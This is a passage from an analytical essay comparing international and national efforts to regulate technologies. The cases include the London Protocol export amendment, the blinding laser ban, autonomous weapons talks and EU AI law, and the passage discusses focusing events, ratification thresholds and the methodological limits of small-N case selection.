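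Demand may have differed too. The IEA's *Carbon Capture and Storage and the London Protocol* (2011) explained that the export ban mainly limited landlocked countries and those that wanted shared storage sites. It described the necessary ratifications as unlikely in the near term and recommended provisional application as probably the quickest way round the problem. The parties agreed to provisional application eight years later.

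Hostility explains little here. Military value had nothing to do with the export amendment, and its text was clear and had commercial support, but most governments have not ratified it. The high threshold only partly explains why it is not in force. The laser protocol needed twenty states and entered into force less than three years after its adoption, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The export amendment has sixteen acceptances and the one on fertilisation has nine, so neither would be in force even if it needed only twenty.

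If the annex procedure had applied to the fertilisation amendment, it would have taken effect on 26 January 2014. This assumes governments would have voted the same way knowing that silence would bind them. Some might also have opted out. Comparing the two cases shows how an agreed text comes into force, but not why governments agree on one.

### AI law in the EU and the global statements

The EU's rules and the summit declarations cover the same models and many of the same companies, and governments worked on them in overlapping years. The EU used numbers to define its categories and imposed binding rules on developers within five years of starting work on AI. This weakens the claims that general-purpose AI changes too fast to regulate or is too vague to define.

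This pair is much weaker evidence about veto rules, because the two efforts are poorly matched. No summit host proposed a treaty, so the declarations are not failed attempts at one. The Council of Europe's convention is a fairer international comparison, and its drafters got a binding text, though a loose one.

A common explanation for the EU's law is that legislators had little to lose because most of the leading developers are foreign. California also has a binding law, even though several of those developers have their headquarters there, so local developers do not make a rule impossible. They may make it narrower, since the governor signed the law only after vetoing a broader bill.

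### A doubtful entry

The laser row has "No" for a focusing event. This is disputable because the Chinese sales leaflet and the American rifle laser of 1995 affected governments much as a disaster might have.

Changing the entry to "Yes" would leave six of the seven binding rules without a focusing event, so such an event would still look unnecessary. But the change would weaken the comparison with autonomous weapons, because the two cases would differ in one more respect and the theory that rules need a disaster would fit them both.

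But the same looser standard has to apply to every row. If a weapon on sale counts, so do armed drones that can strike on their own, and the autonomous weapons entry becomes "Yes". The first IVF birth and the release of ChatGPT would also count, since both showed the public that a technology had arrived. Nearly every row would then be "Yes", and the column could no longer distinguish the cases that led to rules from those that stalled. The finding therefore holds under either standard, as long as the same one applies to all cases.

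The starting date for lasers is less certain. If we count from 1994, when the CCW's experts took up lasers, the ban took four years instead of 24. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons look slow compared with four years but unremarkable compared with 24.

### Limits of the comparison

Comparisons of a few cases depend on assumptions that seldom hold. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four: causes determine outcomes instead of changing their odds, nothing is mismeasured, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. The cases here violate all four. With more debating time in 1985, for example, Parliament might have banned embryo research instead of licensing it five years later. Causes also interact, since a consensus rule matters only if some government is determined to object, and a great power's objection blocks an agreement only where it has a veto, as when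 the United States opposed the landmine treaty without stopping it.

Chance could also produce some of the patterns. If luck alone had picked which seven of the twelve efforts ended in binding rules, national or EU bodies would still have made at least six of those rules in 36 of the 792 possible combinations, or about 4.5 per cent. The table has five explanatory columns, and if each independently had the same chance of producing such a neat split, at least one of them would do so about 21 per cent of the time.

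Several factors also appear together in the same cases. Solar geoengineering and the AI summits both lack a clear line and an existing lever, and both are at stage 1, so the table cannot show which absence matters. Even if each of the five columns is treated as a yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. The table includes failures, but the three oldest efforts are famous largely because they ended in rules, and debates from the same decades that led nowhere are harder to find. The article *Insights and Pitfalls* adds that selection bias matters even to researchers who do not want to generalise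 beyond their own cases.

A different selection might add cases like the 1899 Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. Governments agreed to the ban for a five-year term, but in 1907, as aircraft were improving, too few states ratified a renewal. The five-point scale cannot represent a rule that becomes binding early and then lapses.

The pairs have a similar problem, since the outcomes were known before anyone matched the cases. Gisselquist reports in *Paired comparison and theory development* that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and pairing them afterwards. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare methods of selecting cases and found large differences in how reliably they led to valid conclusions, so reading each case carefully cannot make up for a poor selection method.

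Several outcomes are still open. The group on autonomous weapons has until 2028 to produce an instrument. If governments adopted it as a binding protocol that year, and it then entered into force as quickly as the laser ban did after its adoption, the process would have taken about 18 years. That is six fewer than the laser ban took, which campaigners cite as their model. The EU's AI rules are also new enough that legislators could still weaken them.
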